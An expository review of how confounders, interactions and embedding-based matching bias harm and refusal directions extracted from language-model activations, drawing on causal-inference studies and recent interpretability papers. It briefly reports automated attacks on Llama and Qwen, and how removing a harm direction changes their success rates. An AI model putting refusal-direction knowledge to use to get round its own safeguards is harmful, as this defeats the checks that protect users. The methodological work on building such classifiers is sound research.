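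Fong and Grimmer call this problem *aliasing*. In one experiment they discuss, researchers tested whether appeals to ethnic or community identity increase voting. The treatment text made such an appeal, and the control text encouraged people to recycle. But only the treatment text urged people to vote and mentioned the month of the election, so the researchers couldn't attribute a difference in turnout to the appeal.

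Such experiments are common. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments from two leading political science journals. All 29 survey experiments studied latent treatments, and in 66% of them another attribute of the text might have confounded the result. Yet researchers in this field are advised to write two texts that are identical except for the treatment, which is also how minimal pairs are written. In 97% of these experiments, there was only one text per condition, so the researchers could give each text a lot of attention. In a dataset with hundreds of pairs, each pair gets less attention, but the wording varies more, so incidental differences may cancel out.

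Attributes also occur together in ordinary writing. Lin and colleagues note that humour in film scripts tends to come with optimism and positive emotion. They distinguish the *natural effect* of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from the *isolated effect*, which remains when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without the attribute. Comparing unmatched prompts estimates something like the natural effect of harm, while minimal pairs are an attempt to estimate the isolated effect. The natural effect can be useful for a filter, which may benefit from detecting alarming vocabulary as long as its users' harmful requests contain such vocabulary and their harmless ones don't.

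*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm for finding concepts without anyone writing pairs. It sorts prompts by behaviour, such as how likely the model is to refuse, and looks for the smallest internal changes that turn one behaviour into another. Goyal and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the underlying concepts, up to their order and scale. But the proof assumes that every concept has two classes of behaviour where changing that concept alone can turn one into the other. This is the minimal-pair requirement applied to groups of prompts, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify it for refusal, the real case they study.

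### How imbalance tilts the direction

The difference in means includes a component for every concept whose average amount differs between the two groups. Separating harm from the other attributes shows how much each of them matters. Suppose that harm adds the vector $\tau$ to an activation and that one unit of attribute $k$ adds $\gamma_k$. If everything else averages out, the extracted direction, before any scaling, is

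$$d = \tau + \sum_k \bar\Delta_k\,\gamma_k$$

where $\bar\Delta_k$ is the average within-pair difference in attribute $k$. So the direction equals the harm effect plus each other attribute's effect times its average within-pair difference. Statisticians call the extra sum *omitted-variable bias*.

Take a model with only two numbers per activation. Harm adds $(2, 0)$, and phrasing a prompt as a command adds $(0, 3)$. If 90% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones are commands, the average difference is 0.6, and

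$$d = (2, 0) + 0.6 \times (0, 3) = (2, 1.8)$$

This direction is 42° away from the harm effect. If commands are equally common on both sides, the direction is $(2, 0)$, which matches the harm effect.

The 42° error makes a harmless command look more harmful than a harmful question. The projections onto the tilted direction, measured from a harmless question, are 1.49 for the harmful question, 2.01 for the harmless command and 3.49 for a harmful command. The AUROCs in this example show that whether a test reveals the error depends on its prompts.

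| Test prompts | Commands among harmful | Commands among harmless | AUROC, tilted direction | AUROC, true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training prompts | 90% | 30% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | 30% | 90% | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The tilted direction classifies held-out prompts from the same source almost perfectly, but it does worse than guessing on prompts with the opposite phrasing patterns.

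Small imbalances can also add up to a large error. Suppose the harm effect has length 2, and 200 other attributes each have an effect of length 1, at right angles to the harm effect and to one another. If each attribute has an average within-pair difference of 0.1, one alone would tilt the direction by about 3°, but all 200 together add a vector of length $0.1\sqrt{200} \approx 1.41$, which tilts it by about 35°.

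An attribute drops out of the formula if its average difference is zero or if it has no effect on the outcome. Similarly, Fong and Grimmer's main condition requires the unmeasured attributes to be independent of the treatment or unrelated to the outcome. The second can be realistic in a survey, where the outcome is often a single number that many details of a text won't affect. It is much less realistic for activations, which contain thousands of numbers from which researchers can recover vocabulary, phrasing and even punctuation. Almost any attribute of the text probably has some effect on them, so researchers have to rely almost entirely on the attributes being balanced between the two sides of the pairs.

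Having been edited can itself be an attribute that differs between the two prompts in a pair. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a model may be sensitive to any change in a prompt, even one that preserves its meaning, so a change in output after a targeted edit doesn't prove that the targeted attribute caused it. In a difference in means, the effects of edits tend to cancel if they shift the activations in unrelated directions. But if a language model writes every harmless prompt by revising a harmful one that a person wrote, the harmless prompts all share some of the editing model's style, and the difference-in-means direction includes the difference between that style and the human one.

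### When the effect of harm depends on the topic

The formula assumes that harm adds the same vector to every prompt. Suppose instead that it adds $(2, 0)$ to requests about privacy and $(2, 2)$ to requests about fraud, and that the two members of every pair match perfectly in topic and everything else. If a share $m$ of the pairs is about fraud, the direction is

$$d = (2, 0) + m\,(0, 2)$$

With equal numbers of each topic, this gives $(2, 1)$. With 90% fraud it gives $(2, 1.8)$, the same vector as the dataset with too many commands. This time there is no confounding, because $(2, 1.8)$ is the correct average effect for that mix of topics. It is 3° from the effect of harm in fraud requests but 42° from the effect in privacy requests. Matching on topic removes topic's own effect but not its influence on the effect of harm.

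Statisticians call this an *interaction*. Fong and Grimmer warn that, because of interactions, an experiment with one pair of texts estimates only a local effect, which may not hold for other texts. Lin and colleagues define an isolated effect as an average over some target distribution of the remaining text. They discuss taking that remaining text from all the texts in a collection or only from those that have the attribute. Researchers who start with harmful prompts and write a harmless partner for each are estimating the average effect over the topics of harmful prompts. Starting with harmless prompts and making them harmful gives a different average, even if every pair is perfect.

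Confounding and interactions can also occur together. In a hypothetical example from Fong and Grimmer, negative advertising lowers turnout by 5 percentage points for one kind of advertisement and by 11 for another. Each kind makes up half of the advertisements, so the average effect is −8 points. But the first kind makes up three-quarters of the negative advertisements and only a third of the others, and turnout differs between the kinds even when the advertisements aren't negative. So simply comparing negative advertisements with the rest gives an estimate of −10.7 points.

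### Can researchers measure every confounder?

The analogy with medicine is imperfect, partly because researchers can check for confounders more easily in a minimal-pair dataset. A study of smoking can go wrong because of a gene that nobody has measured. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text, so every possible confounder is in the text too, and researchers can go back and measure any new one they think of.

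Fong and Grimmer did this in an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong. They tested whether mentioning a commitment the United States had made to Hong Kong increased support, and they wrote 100 versions of the passage about it. Texts with this passage mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s more often, and these dates might have affected readers by themselves. Because the dates varied from text to text, Fong and Grimmer could control for them afterwards. Doing so reduced the estimated effect from 5.23 to 4.74 points on a 100-point scale, and from 2.68 to 2.54 in a replication.

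Sood proposes a similar check for minimal pairs. For each pair, researchers would measure the change in attributes such as length, sentiment and how predictable the wording is, and see whether pairs with larger changes also differ more along the extracted direction. This can reveal attributes whose changes vary from pair to pair. It would miss an attribute that changes by the same amount in every pair, because a constant change can't correlate with anything, so researchers also need to look at the average differences.

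But researchers can't account for everything in the text, because the text also determines whether the prompt is harmful. A complete description of a prompt would give away its label, and no prompt with the opposite label would fit the same description. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show that a partial description can have the same problem if it is detailed enough. Suppose the best possible classifier, given only the description, gets the label wrong for a share $R$ of the prompts. Any prompt whose chance of being harmful, given its description, is between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ adds at least $\alpha$ to the expected number of errors. The share of such prompts is therefore at most

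$$\frac{R}{\alpha}$$

For example, if a classifier can identify harmful prompts from their activations with 98% accuracy, $R$ is at most 0.02. At most 20% of the prompts can then have between a 10% and a 90% chance of being harmful, given their activations. The rest have few or no comparable prompts with the opposite label. Matching on text embeddings can have the same problem if they encode harm.

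Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a crude description of the text leaves out confounders and a detailed one, such as an embedding, comes close to violating overlap. They consider overlap a reasonable assumption in practice because every description is incomplete, but Neubrander and colleagues regard it as especially fragile for text. The second view seems safer for harm because classifiers can easily identify the label.

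Fong and Grimmer add that no dataset could be balanced on every conceivable attribute. For example, flipping a random 20% of the harm labels produces what is formally an attribute of the texts, and it correlates with harm by construction. Nobody would want to balance it, because that would remove the harm. Researchers need a list of attributes that are conceptually distinct from harm, and it isn't always obvious which ones are.

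### Which words belong to the harm?

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote minimal pairs for 11 categories of harm. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. The swap makes the request harmless, but it also replaces drug vocabulary with gardening vocabulary. It is unclear whether the word "cannabis" is a confounder or part of the harm.

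Researchers have good reasons to treat such words as part of the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues study positive and negative reviews, where words like "loved" and "hated" define the treatment, so adjusting for them would remove it. They therefore mask these words before computing a description of the rest of the text. Fong and Grimmer similarly regard tone as part of what makes an advertisement negative and advise against adjusting for it.

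But the right choice depends on the question. When Fong and Grimmer analysed reactions to Donald Trump's tweets, they did adjust for positive sentiment, because they wanted to know whether people disliked his attacks on the media and Hillary Clinton for their content or only for being negative. Sentiment was a possible confounder for that question, although much the same attribute was part of the treatment for the advertisements. The adjustment shrank the estimated effect of the attacks on Democrats' ratings from −45 to −34, on a scale from −200 to 200.

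Fong and Grimmer also consider attributes that occur only when the treatment is present. Researchers can measure such an attribute and adjust for it, or include it in their definition of the treatment. For minimal pairs, this suggests asking whether the attribute can occur without harm. The word "cannabis" can appear in a harmless question about the history of prohibition, so researchers who care about harm itself can treat the word as a confounder and look for harmless prompts that contain it. Another pair by Park, Jeong and colleagues contrasts copying a coworker's private files "without them knowing" with backing up one's own. Secrecy can be harmless too, as in planning a surprise party. An intent to hurt somebody is harder to find in a harmless request, so it makes more sense to count it as part of the harm.

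No single pair can isolate harm, because swapping cannabis for tomatoes also changes everything else that distinguishes the two. Masking is also harder for harm than for sentiment, because there is no fixed list of words to mask.

Harm is also an odd treatment because, unlike a person who takes up smoking, a prompt can't become harmful and remain the same prompt. So the "probability that a prompt is harmful", given its topic and phrasing, is the share of the dataset's prompts with that topic and phrasing that are harmful, which depends on how people wrote and collected the dataset. Overlap and balance are therefore properties of a collection of prompts, and a direction can be well balanced on one collection and badly balanced on another.

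The researchers' labels may also differ from what the model detects. Neubrander and colleagues assume that readers perceive the treatment exactly as labeled. This assumption is plausible when particular words define the treatment. It is less plausible for harm, which a model might not detect if the request uses slang or depends on obscure facts. In the example with commands, suppose the model detects harm in only half of the harmful prompts. The average harm effect falls to $(1, 0)$, but commands still contribute $(0, 1.8)$, so the error grows from 42° to 61°.

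### One harm or many?

Consistency requires harm to be a single treatment, but snooping, forgery and insults have little in common as pieces of text. Epidemiologists argue over a similar problem with obesity. Nobody assigns people to be obese, and the effect of losing weight on mortality may depend on whether a person exercises or has liposuction. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes the argument that a causal claim about obesity is meaningless unless it specifies the intervention, but objects that this would rule out many useful causal claims. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* discusses the less restrictive approach of comparing several interventions. If weight-loss methods that work in different ways all improve health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself is probably responsible.

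*Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes the general problem as unrecognised *versions of treatment*. Suppose harm of kind $v$ has the effect $\tau_v$ and makes up a share $p_v$ of the pairs. Then even with perfect balance, the direction is the weighted average

$$d = \sum_v p_v\,\tau_v$$

The weights hardly matter if the effects are nearly parallel. Otherwise, the direction depends on which harms the researchers included and may match none of them well.

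Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, studied 55 subcategories of harm, from employment scams to racial hate. They trained a probe for each on an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using 10 harmful prompts per subcategory and 10 Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples. Accuracy on held-out data averaged 0.90. They then combined the probes by taking the highest score and tested the combination on harmful prompts from HarmBench and school mathematics problems. Average accuracy dropped to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. The drop shows that the probes as a group generalize poorly to new datasets. It doesn't show whether a probe for one kind of harm works on another, which the researchers didn't test.

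The 55 probes were very similar. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of their weight vectors. This could be because the model has a common representation of harm, or because the probes shared the same harmless prompts. Suppose that two kinds of harm have average activations of $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and the Alpaca prompts average $(0, 0)$. The two difference vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and one direction accounts for 99% of their squared length. The first coordinate could stand for harm, or for any other way in which the harmful prompts all differ from Alpaca.

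Other results from the same study make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The subcategories include tax planning and lobbying, which aren't harmful in the way that racial hate is. One probe scored the word "client" 0.83 out of 1 in a sentence about a client who had adopted a puppy. When Shah and colleagues grouped the probes by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. Subtracting the common direction from the activations cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama from 94% to 50%, though the attack on a Qwen model still succeeded every time. But the subtraction also moves activations towards those of Alpaca's ordinary instructions, which might make the answers safer whatever the direction represents.

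Park, Jeong and colleagues use the same taxonomy but give each category its own harmless partners, with 100 pairs per category. They computed a direction for each of the 11 categories and a general direction from pairs in all of them. They then removed the component of each category's direction that lay along the general one and called the remainder the *category residual*. If harm were a single treatment and the pairs differed in nothing else, the residuals would contain only noise.

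To find out what the residuals represented, they added each one to a model's activations while it processed a harmless instruction, then asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence produced the most "harmful" answers in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The category rankings were similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, so they are unlikely to be noise. The paper concludes that some residuals represent harm beyond the general direction and others mainly represent the category's subject matter. Both findings are problems for the single-treatment view. The first suggests that kinds of harm differ in their effects, and the second suggests that subject matter affects the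 direction even with minimal pairs, presumably through swaps like the one from cannabis to tomatoes.

Refusal is also correlated with harm in these pairs, because Park, Jeong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Refusal therefore differs in every pair, and the formula gives its effect full weight.

There is also evidence that different kinds of harmful output depend on some of the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies the weights that matter most when a model produces one kind of harmful output. Removing them also substantially reduced other kinds. The sets of weights for two kinds of harm overlapped considerably, but they had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions. These results concern how models write harmful text, and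 models might recognise harmful requests in some other way.

Separate effects at one layer may also contribute to a common effect at later layers. When Park, Jeong and colleagues added a category residual at one layer, the activations at later layers usually moved closer to the general harm direction, and did so more than when they added random directions. So a dataset may come closer to satisfying consistency at some layers than at others, and researchers who pool several kinds of harm would need to compare the directions for those harms at the layer they intend to use.

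## What does matching on embedding similarity leave unbalanced?

Writing a harmless partner for every harmful prompt takes time, and the writer's habits can end up in the direction. Researchers can instead match on embedding similarity, using an encoder (the model that computes the embeddings) to choose similar partners from a large pool of existing harmless prompts. Two prompts with very close embeddings probably share a topic and much of their wording, but they may still differ in more than harm.

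The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode every prompt and scale each embedding to length one.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every harmful prompt with every harmless one.
3. Pair each harmful prompt with the harmless prompt that has the highest cosine.
4. Drop the pairs whose cosine is below a cut-off, which statisticians call a *caliper*.

If $e_i$ is the embedding of harmful prompt $i$, $e_j$ the embedding of harmless prompt $j$, and $c$ the cut-off, the partner of prompt $i$ is

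$$m(i) = \arg\max_j \; e_i \cdot e_j, \qquad \text{kept only if } e_i \cdot e_{m(i)} \ge c$$

Researchers also have to decide whether a harmless prompt can appear in several pairs, whether a harmful prompt can have several partners, and whether to choose partners one at a time or minimise the total distance across all pairs. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, warns that the estimate may depend on the cut-off and other choices like these.

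### Tests on news, hospital notes and journal articles

Social scientists have tested text matching on documents much longer than prompts. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) tried to pair 1,796 Fox News articles with CNN articles about the same events. They combined 26 ways of turning an article into numbers with five distance measures, giving 130 methods. For most methods, they set the cut-off from that method's own distances over all 2.8 million possible pairs. This is sensible because a cosine similarity of 0.9 can be unusually high with one encoder and ordinary with another.

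The methods produced very different matches. Thirteen found no pairs. The other 117 found 30,647 different pairs in total, and 77% of those came from only one method. About 450 readers rated a sample of 505 pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event). Cosine similarity on plain word counts did best. One version of it found 582 pairs with an average rating of about 7, while the method that found the most pairs, 1,605, averaged 1.4. Cosines between word counts predicted the readers' ratings considerably better than cosines between Word2Vec embeddings, an early type that averages one vector per word.

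Today's encoders are much better than Word2Vec, so that ranking may no longer hold. The ratings also measured only whether two articles covered the same event. An encoder could do very well on this test without capturing tone, and Mozer and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for matching on style or tone.

The same paper contains a good argument for text matching, which can balance attributes that researchers haven't listed. The paper compares intensive-care patients with sepsis who did or did not receive a heart ultrasound. Before matching, nurses' notes mentioned Lasix, a drug for heart failure, for 10% of the patients who had the scan and 28% of the others. Matching on numerical records, such as age and laboratory results, barely narrowed this gap. Matching on the notes as well narrowed it considerably, even though nobody had specified the drug as a variable to match on.

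Better balance doesn't remove all of the bias, however. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020), Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen took 3,201 articles on international relations and simulated a treatment with an effect of −0.2 on a simulated outcome. Articles that used quantitative methods were less likely to get the treatment and had higher outcomes, but the matching used only the text. A simple comparison of treated and untreated articles was off by −0.113. Matching on topics reduced the error to −0.034, and their method, which also matches on how strongly an article's words predict treatment, reduced it to −0.022.

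That is about 80% less bias, but it required discarding more than a third of the treated articles. This is probably a favourable case, because quantitative articles contain many telltale words such as "model", "estimate" and "data". Sarcasm would be harder to balance because it has no such vocabulary.

### Why a high similarity score does not prove balance

Suppose that every pair in a dataset has a cosine of 0.95, which sounds very close. For vectors of length one, the distance between partners is then

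$$\lVert e_i - e_j \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

A difference in means averages these gaps. If 200 pairs differ in unrelated directions, the gaps mostly cancel, and the average difference has a length of about $0.32/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.02$. If all 200 pairs differ in the same direction, the average difference is still 0.32, about 14 times as large. The average similarity score is 0.95 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

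Real datasets fall in between. Suppose each gap has a part of length 0.1 that is the same in every pair and a part of length 0.3 that is unrelated from pair to pair. The common part makes up only a tenth of the squared distance, but averaging cancels almost all of the unrelated part, so the average difference has a length of about 0.10.

How large a shift of 0.10 is depends on how much prompts vary in that direction. If embeddings with 768 numbers were spread evenly in all directions, their standard deviation along any one of them would be $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. A shift of 0.10 is nearly three times that, and a classifier using this direction alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.975. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the AUROC would differ, but the example shows that two groups can be easy to tell apart even when every prompt has a very close partner.

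An encoder can also leave out an attribute. Two prompts that differ only in that attribute then have a cosine similarity of 1, so matching doesn't balance it. Roberts and colleagues give the example of two Chinese social media posts about a large public march, one describing a holiday parade and the other a political protest. A summary by topic could make the posts look equivalent, although a censor would treat them differently. The researchers warn that their own summary also omits sentiment, word order, punctuation and spacing.

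Attributes that don't affect the embedding are a particular problem for concept directions. The encoder is used to choose the pairs, but the direction is computed from the activations of a different model, the language model under study. That model processes every token, including punctuation, so these attributes can still have a large effect on the direction.

### Why the closest pairs are often borderline cases

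A better encoder would capture more attributes, but it would also capture more of the harm. The distance between a harmful prompt and a harmless one would then include the difference in harm, which researchers want to keep. Choosing the closest partner would shrink that difference along with the others.

Suppose that making a prompt clearly harmful, with everything else unchanged, moves its embedding by 0.5. The two versions form a perfect minimal pair, but their cosine is only

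$$1 - \frac{0.5^2}{2} = 0.875$$

A cut-off of 0.95 would reject this pair. Even if nothing else differed, it would accept only pairs in which harm moves the embedding by 0.32 or less, about 63% of the full contrast. The pairs that pass might look like "How do I read my teenager's messages?" and "How do I see who my teenager is messaging?", where people could reasonably disagree about which request is worse.

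Some close pairs do differ clearly in harm. "How do I sign her name on this cheque?" and "How do I sign my name on this cheque?" differ by one short word, and many encoders would probably place them close together. But a high cosine similarity doesn't distinguish a pair like this from a borderline one.

Nearly identical prompts may also have opposite labels because one was labelled wrongly. Roberts and colleagues used such errors in a study of censorship, pairing censored posts with nearly identical ones that the censors had missed. This worked because they were studying what happens to people after censorship, which doesn't require the censor to be consistent. But a harm label is supposed to describe the prompt itself. If two prompts make the same request and only one is labelled harmful, one of the labels is wrong, and the pair adds only noise to a harm direction.

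Dropping pairs below the cut-off also changes the mix of texts in the sample. After matching, the censored posts were more often about environmental protests and less often about human rights lawyers and central politics. In a separate analysis of citations, the matched articles by women were on average three years older than the full set and 8 percentage points more likely to have a tenured author. Roberts and colleagues report these differences because their estimates apply only to the texts that remain.

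In a harm dataset, matching is most likely to drop the blatant prompts, because nothing in a pool of harmless prompts resembles them. The remaining pairs show the effect of harm on prompts that closely resemble harmless ones. A developer who wants to catch subtle requests may prefer this estimate, but it could be a poor guide to harm in general. It is also more vulnerable to bias, because if the contrast in harm shrinks while a difference in phrasing stays the same size, phrasing makes up more of the direction.

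A smaller contrast is also harder to estimate. For *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write about 2 million short stories on 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. The two stories in a pair share a premise, characters, genre and language. For each concept, the researchers computed differences in means from separate batches of stories and compared the results. The batches agreed less when the two sides had more similar vocabulary, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The estimate for "Truthfulness vs lying" was among the slowest 5% to stabilize.

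This matters mainly for small datasets. With 250 stories per side, directions from two batches had a cosine of about 0.99 for the typical concept, but with eight per side the cosine was 0.39–0.47. The eight-story directions still separated new stories with median AUROCs of 0.81–0.93, so a good score on held-out data doesn't show that a direction is stable across batches. A strict similarity cut-off can therefore make the direction less stable, because it leaves fewer pairs when the remaining contrast requires more.

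Filtering can select borderline cases even without pairing. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts from 161,430 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset. In each round, it trains a classifier on word frequencies and keeps the half of the harmful prompts that the classifier is worst at separating from harmless ones. By the end, word frequencies no longer distinguish the two groups. This balances vocabulary directly, but it favours prompts whose wording least reveals their harm, and it could also favour mislabelled ones. The labels come from the original dataset, and the prompts were not judged again. Three language models later checked whether each request was feasible, but not whether it was harmful.

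Encoding only a text's nouns and verbs would not work well for keeping harm out of the embeddings, because "forge" is a verb and "blackmail" can be a noun or a verb. Mozer and colleagues matched news articles using only nouns and verbs when they compared how favourably outlets covered the two main American parties, so as not to match on language closely tied to favourability.

### Attributes that can survive matching

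The table gives invented pairs that an encoder might match because their subject matter is similar. The members of each pair differ in harm and in at least one other way.

| Attribute | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Register | how do i copy my mates essay lol | How should I cite a friend's essay? |
| Word rarity | How do I forge a doctor's note? | How do I get a doctor's note? |
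| Specificity | How do I read Sam's texts while he's in the shower? | How do I read texts on a new phone? |
| Length | Write a fake review of my café that praises the cakes, the staff and the garden. | Write a review of a café. |
| Emotional tone | Write a note telling Priya that nobody wants her at the party. | Write a note telling Priya that everybody wants her at the party. |
| Traces of the writer | need fake reference letter asap | Could you help me draft a reference letter for a former colleague? |
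| Final token | Help me copy the answers in tomorrow's test | Help me prepare answers for tomorrow's test. |

These pairs become a problem when the harmful prompts are, on average, chattier, longer or colder in tone than the harmless ones. A single such pair among hundreds would hardly matter.

*Register* affects many concept directions. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories to models in several formats, such as bare text or a chatbot's reply to a request. Directions from the two least similar formats had average cosines of 0.90–0.92, a difference they attribute to register. Directions for the manner of a response, such as "verbosity vs terseness", changed the most, while moral and emotional ones, such as "physical violence vs physical safety", hardly changed.

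That is mildly reassuring for harm. But the format changed on both sides of each pair, so most of its effect could cancel. The effect of a chatty style doesn't cancel if only the harmful prompts are chatty.

*Word rarity* is hard to balance because rare words seldom help find a match. In the hospital study, the best method ignored every word that appeared in fewer than four of the 2,401 notes, so it could not balance those words directly. Modern encoders break rare words into pieces and probably keep some information about them.

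Roberts and colleagues found a different problem in their study of citations. Matching balanced the words that best predicted an author's gender, such as "interview", but made the imbalance substantially worse for words that predicted it weakly. They expected this to cause little bias because those words were already nearly balanced before matching. The risk may be greater for a concept direction, where many slight imbalances can add up. None of these studies measured how much word rarity contributes to a harm direction.

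Topic summaries also discard specificity. In the method of Roberts and colleagues, "tax", "tariff" and "economic" can all count towards the same topic, so a detailed text can match a vague one. Mozer and colleagues found that keeping individual keywords, such as the airline's name in a story about a crash, seemed important for good matches on news. If the encoder gives such details little weight, a prompt that names a person, a time and a place could still match a general question about the same subject.

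*Length* can differ for a similar reason. Roberts and colleagues measure the share of a text devoted to each topic, so a short text and a long one can match perfectly. They suggest adding length as a separate matching variable if it might be a confounder.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. Its control data pair a polite reply with a sound one, without controlling for length. The polite replies were 29% longer than the sound ones and contained 37% more hedging words. Exclamation marks appeared in 41% of the polite replies and none of the sound ones.

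These differences seem to have affected the model. After training on the control pairs, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging was 0.26 in a separate test, compared with 0.07 for the base model. For the harmful pairs, the paper's instructions to the writing model assigned length and hedging batch by batch. In the medical set, the two sides then differed by only 6% in length and 2% in hedging. So length and hedging are easy to balance if researchers plan for them.

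### Warmth, authorship and the last token

*Emotional tone* is harder to balance, because people who cause harm are often cold or hostile about it. In the open model Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the directions for "care vs harm" and "warmth vs coldness" had a cosine of 0.85, while the median cosine between warmth and all the other concepts was 0.16. Since $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$, about 72% of the squared length of the care–harm direction lies along the warmth direction.

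The two directions are still distinct. The researchers estimated how much each direction would vary with a new sample of stories, and every concept was separated from its nearest neighbour by more than 2.4 times that amount. The overlap could mean that the model represents care as a form of warmth, or that stories about caring people contain warmer prose. Comparing the pairs cannot show which explanation is right, because tone changes whenever harm does.

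The problem extends beyond care and harm. The largest component shared by the 1,036 directions was valence, or how good or bad something seems, and it accounted for 23–25% of their total squared length in three models. As a check, Scherbakov and colleagues computed a direction from five-star and one-star product reviews, and it had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept direction. A harm direction might therefore flag an angry product review that involves no harm.

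One experiment counts against the idea that such directions only reflect vocabulary. For ten concepts, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with bland nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94–0.98 with the originals, though one fell to 0.78. So most of these directions don't depend on a short list of words. But the directions could still reflect tone, which is spread over a whole story and could easily survive the removal of 60 words. The stories also describe characters causing harm, and a model might represent a user's harmful request differently.

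*Traces of the writer* affect a direction even when the same writer produces both sides. Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from one story-writing model with directions from the other and found a median cosine of about 0.87. Comparing each language with the rest gave about 0.95, and comparing each genre with the rest gave about 0.92. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lower agreement between writers, because each writer contributed more stories per concept than any language or genre did.

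Each direction still classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with median AUROCs above 0.99. The writers seem to express the same contrast in somewhat different ways, and each direction includes some of its writer's style. With embedding matching, the harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections with different authors, so any difference in style that the encoder doesn't happen to balance can enter the direction.

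Matching on embedding similarity can leave the *final token* unbalanced, because an encoder that summarises the whole text probably gives a full stop little weight. This matters because researchers often measure activations at that token. In Llorente-Saguer's test, final punctuation alone nearly separated AdvBench from Alpaca. Punctuation may also affect how clearly a concept shows up in the activations. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that, from an early layer onwards, their directions stood out most from noise at punctuation marks. At layer 22, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.16 at punctuation and 1.64 at content words such as nouns and verbs. The model seems to gather information about the preceding text at punctuation. If harmless prompts end in full stops and harmful ones don't, their last-token activations could differ both because the tokens are different and because one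 reveals more about the rest of the prompt. Researchers would do better to make the endings identical before matching.

### Checking for balance

The obvious check is to measure every attribute on the list. Statisticians usually report the *standardised difference*, which divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

$$d_k = \frac{\bar x_k^{+} - \bar x_k^{-}}{\sqrt{(s_{k+}^2 + s_{k-}^2)/2}}$$

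Here $\bar x_k^{+}$ and $\bar x_k^{-}$ are the averages of attribute $k$ among the harmful and harmless prompts, and $s_{k+}$ and $s_{k-}$ are the standard deviations. Before matching, the gap of 18 percentage points in mentions of Lasix is a standardised difference of about 0.47. Mozer and colleagues note that thresholds for acceptable balance are often arbitrary.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* also reports the share of pairs in which one side has more of an attribute, which should be close to 50%. This can reveal an imbalance that the standardised difference misses. If prompt lengths vary from 5 to 50 words and the harmful prompt is always one word longer than its partner, the standardised difference is tiny but the share is 100%. Neither figure covers the whole distribution. If harmful prompts of 10 and 30 words are each paired with a harmless prompt of 20 words, the average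 lengths match and the share is 50%, but the harmful prompts vary more in length.

Researchers can also check the matches with a measure they didn't use to make them. Roberts and colleagues match on word counts, which ignore word order, and then check the result with *string kernels*, which compare sequences of characters. If the matched texts are also more similar on string kernels, that suggests the matching captured more than word counts. For prompts, researchers could match with one encoder and check with another, although both encoders may omit the same attributes.

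Researchers should also read the pairs. Roberts and colleagues recommend looking for important distinctions that the encoder has blurred and for matches that are too loose. Readers can do this fairly reliably. In the news experiment, average ratings from two separate groups correlated at 0.85. But readers judge one pair at a time, so they may not notice if the harmless prompt is slightly more polite in pair after pair.

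The average difference between the paired embeddings can reveal such a pattern. To estimate how long this average would be by chance, researchers can swap the two members of randomly chosen pairs, recompute the average, and repeat this many times. For the 200 pairs with cosines of 0.95, random swaps would give a length of about 0.02. An observed length of 0.10 would show that the pairs differ in a consistent way, but not what the difference is. Harm itself should produce a consistent difference if the encoder represents it.

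Training a classifier to tell the two sides apart leads to the same problem. Scherbakov and colleagues carefully paired stories with the same premise and characters, but a scorer that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases still separated the two sides of a typical concept with an AUROC of 0.986. Removing 107 common function words, such as "the" and "to", lowered it only to 0.984. Some of the telltale words belong to the concept, so the high score does not by itself show a serious failure of matching. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one, and it would be strange to write about admissions while avoiding apologies.

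A high classifier score can therefore mean that the prompts differ in style, in harm, or both. Requiring a score near 0.5 doesn't solve this, because if a classifier could detect harm perfectly, only a dataset with no difference in harm would pass. *Which Words a Model Fears* avoids this extreme by filtering with a weak classifier that uses only word frequencies. The prompts that remain can still differ in harm because of how their words combine, but they can also differ in style for the same reason.

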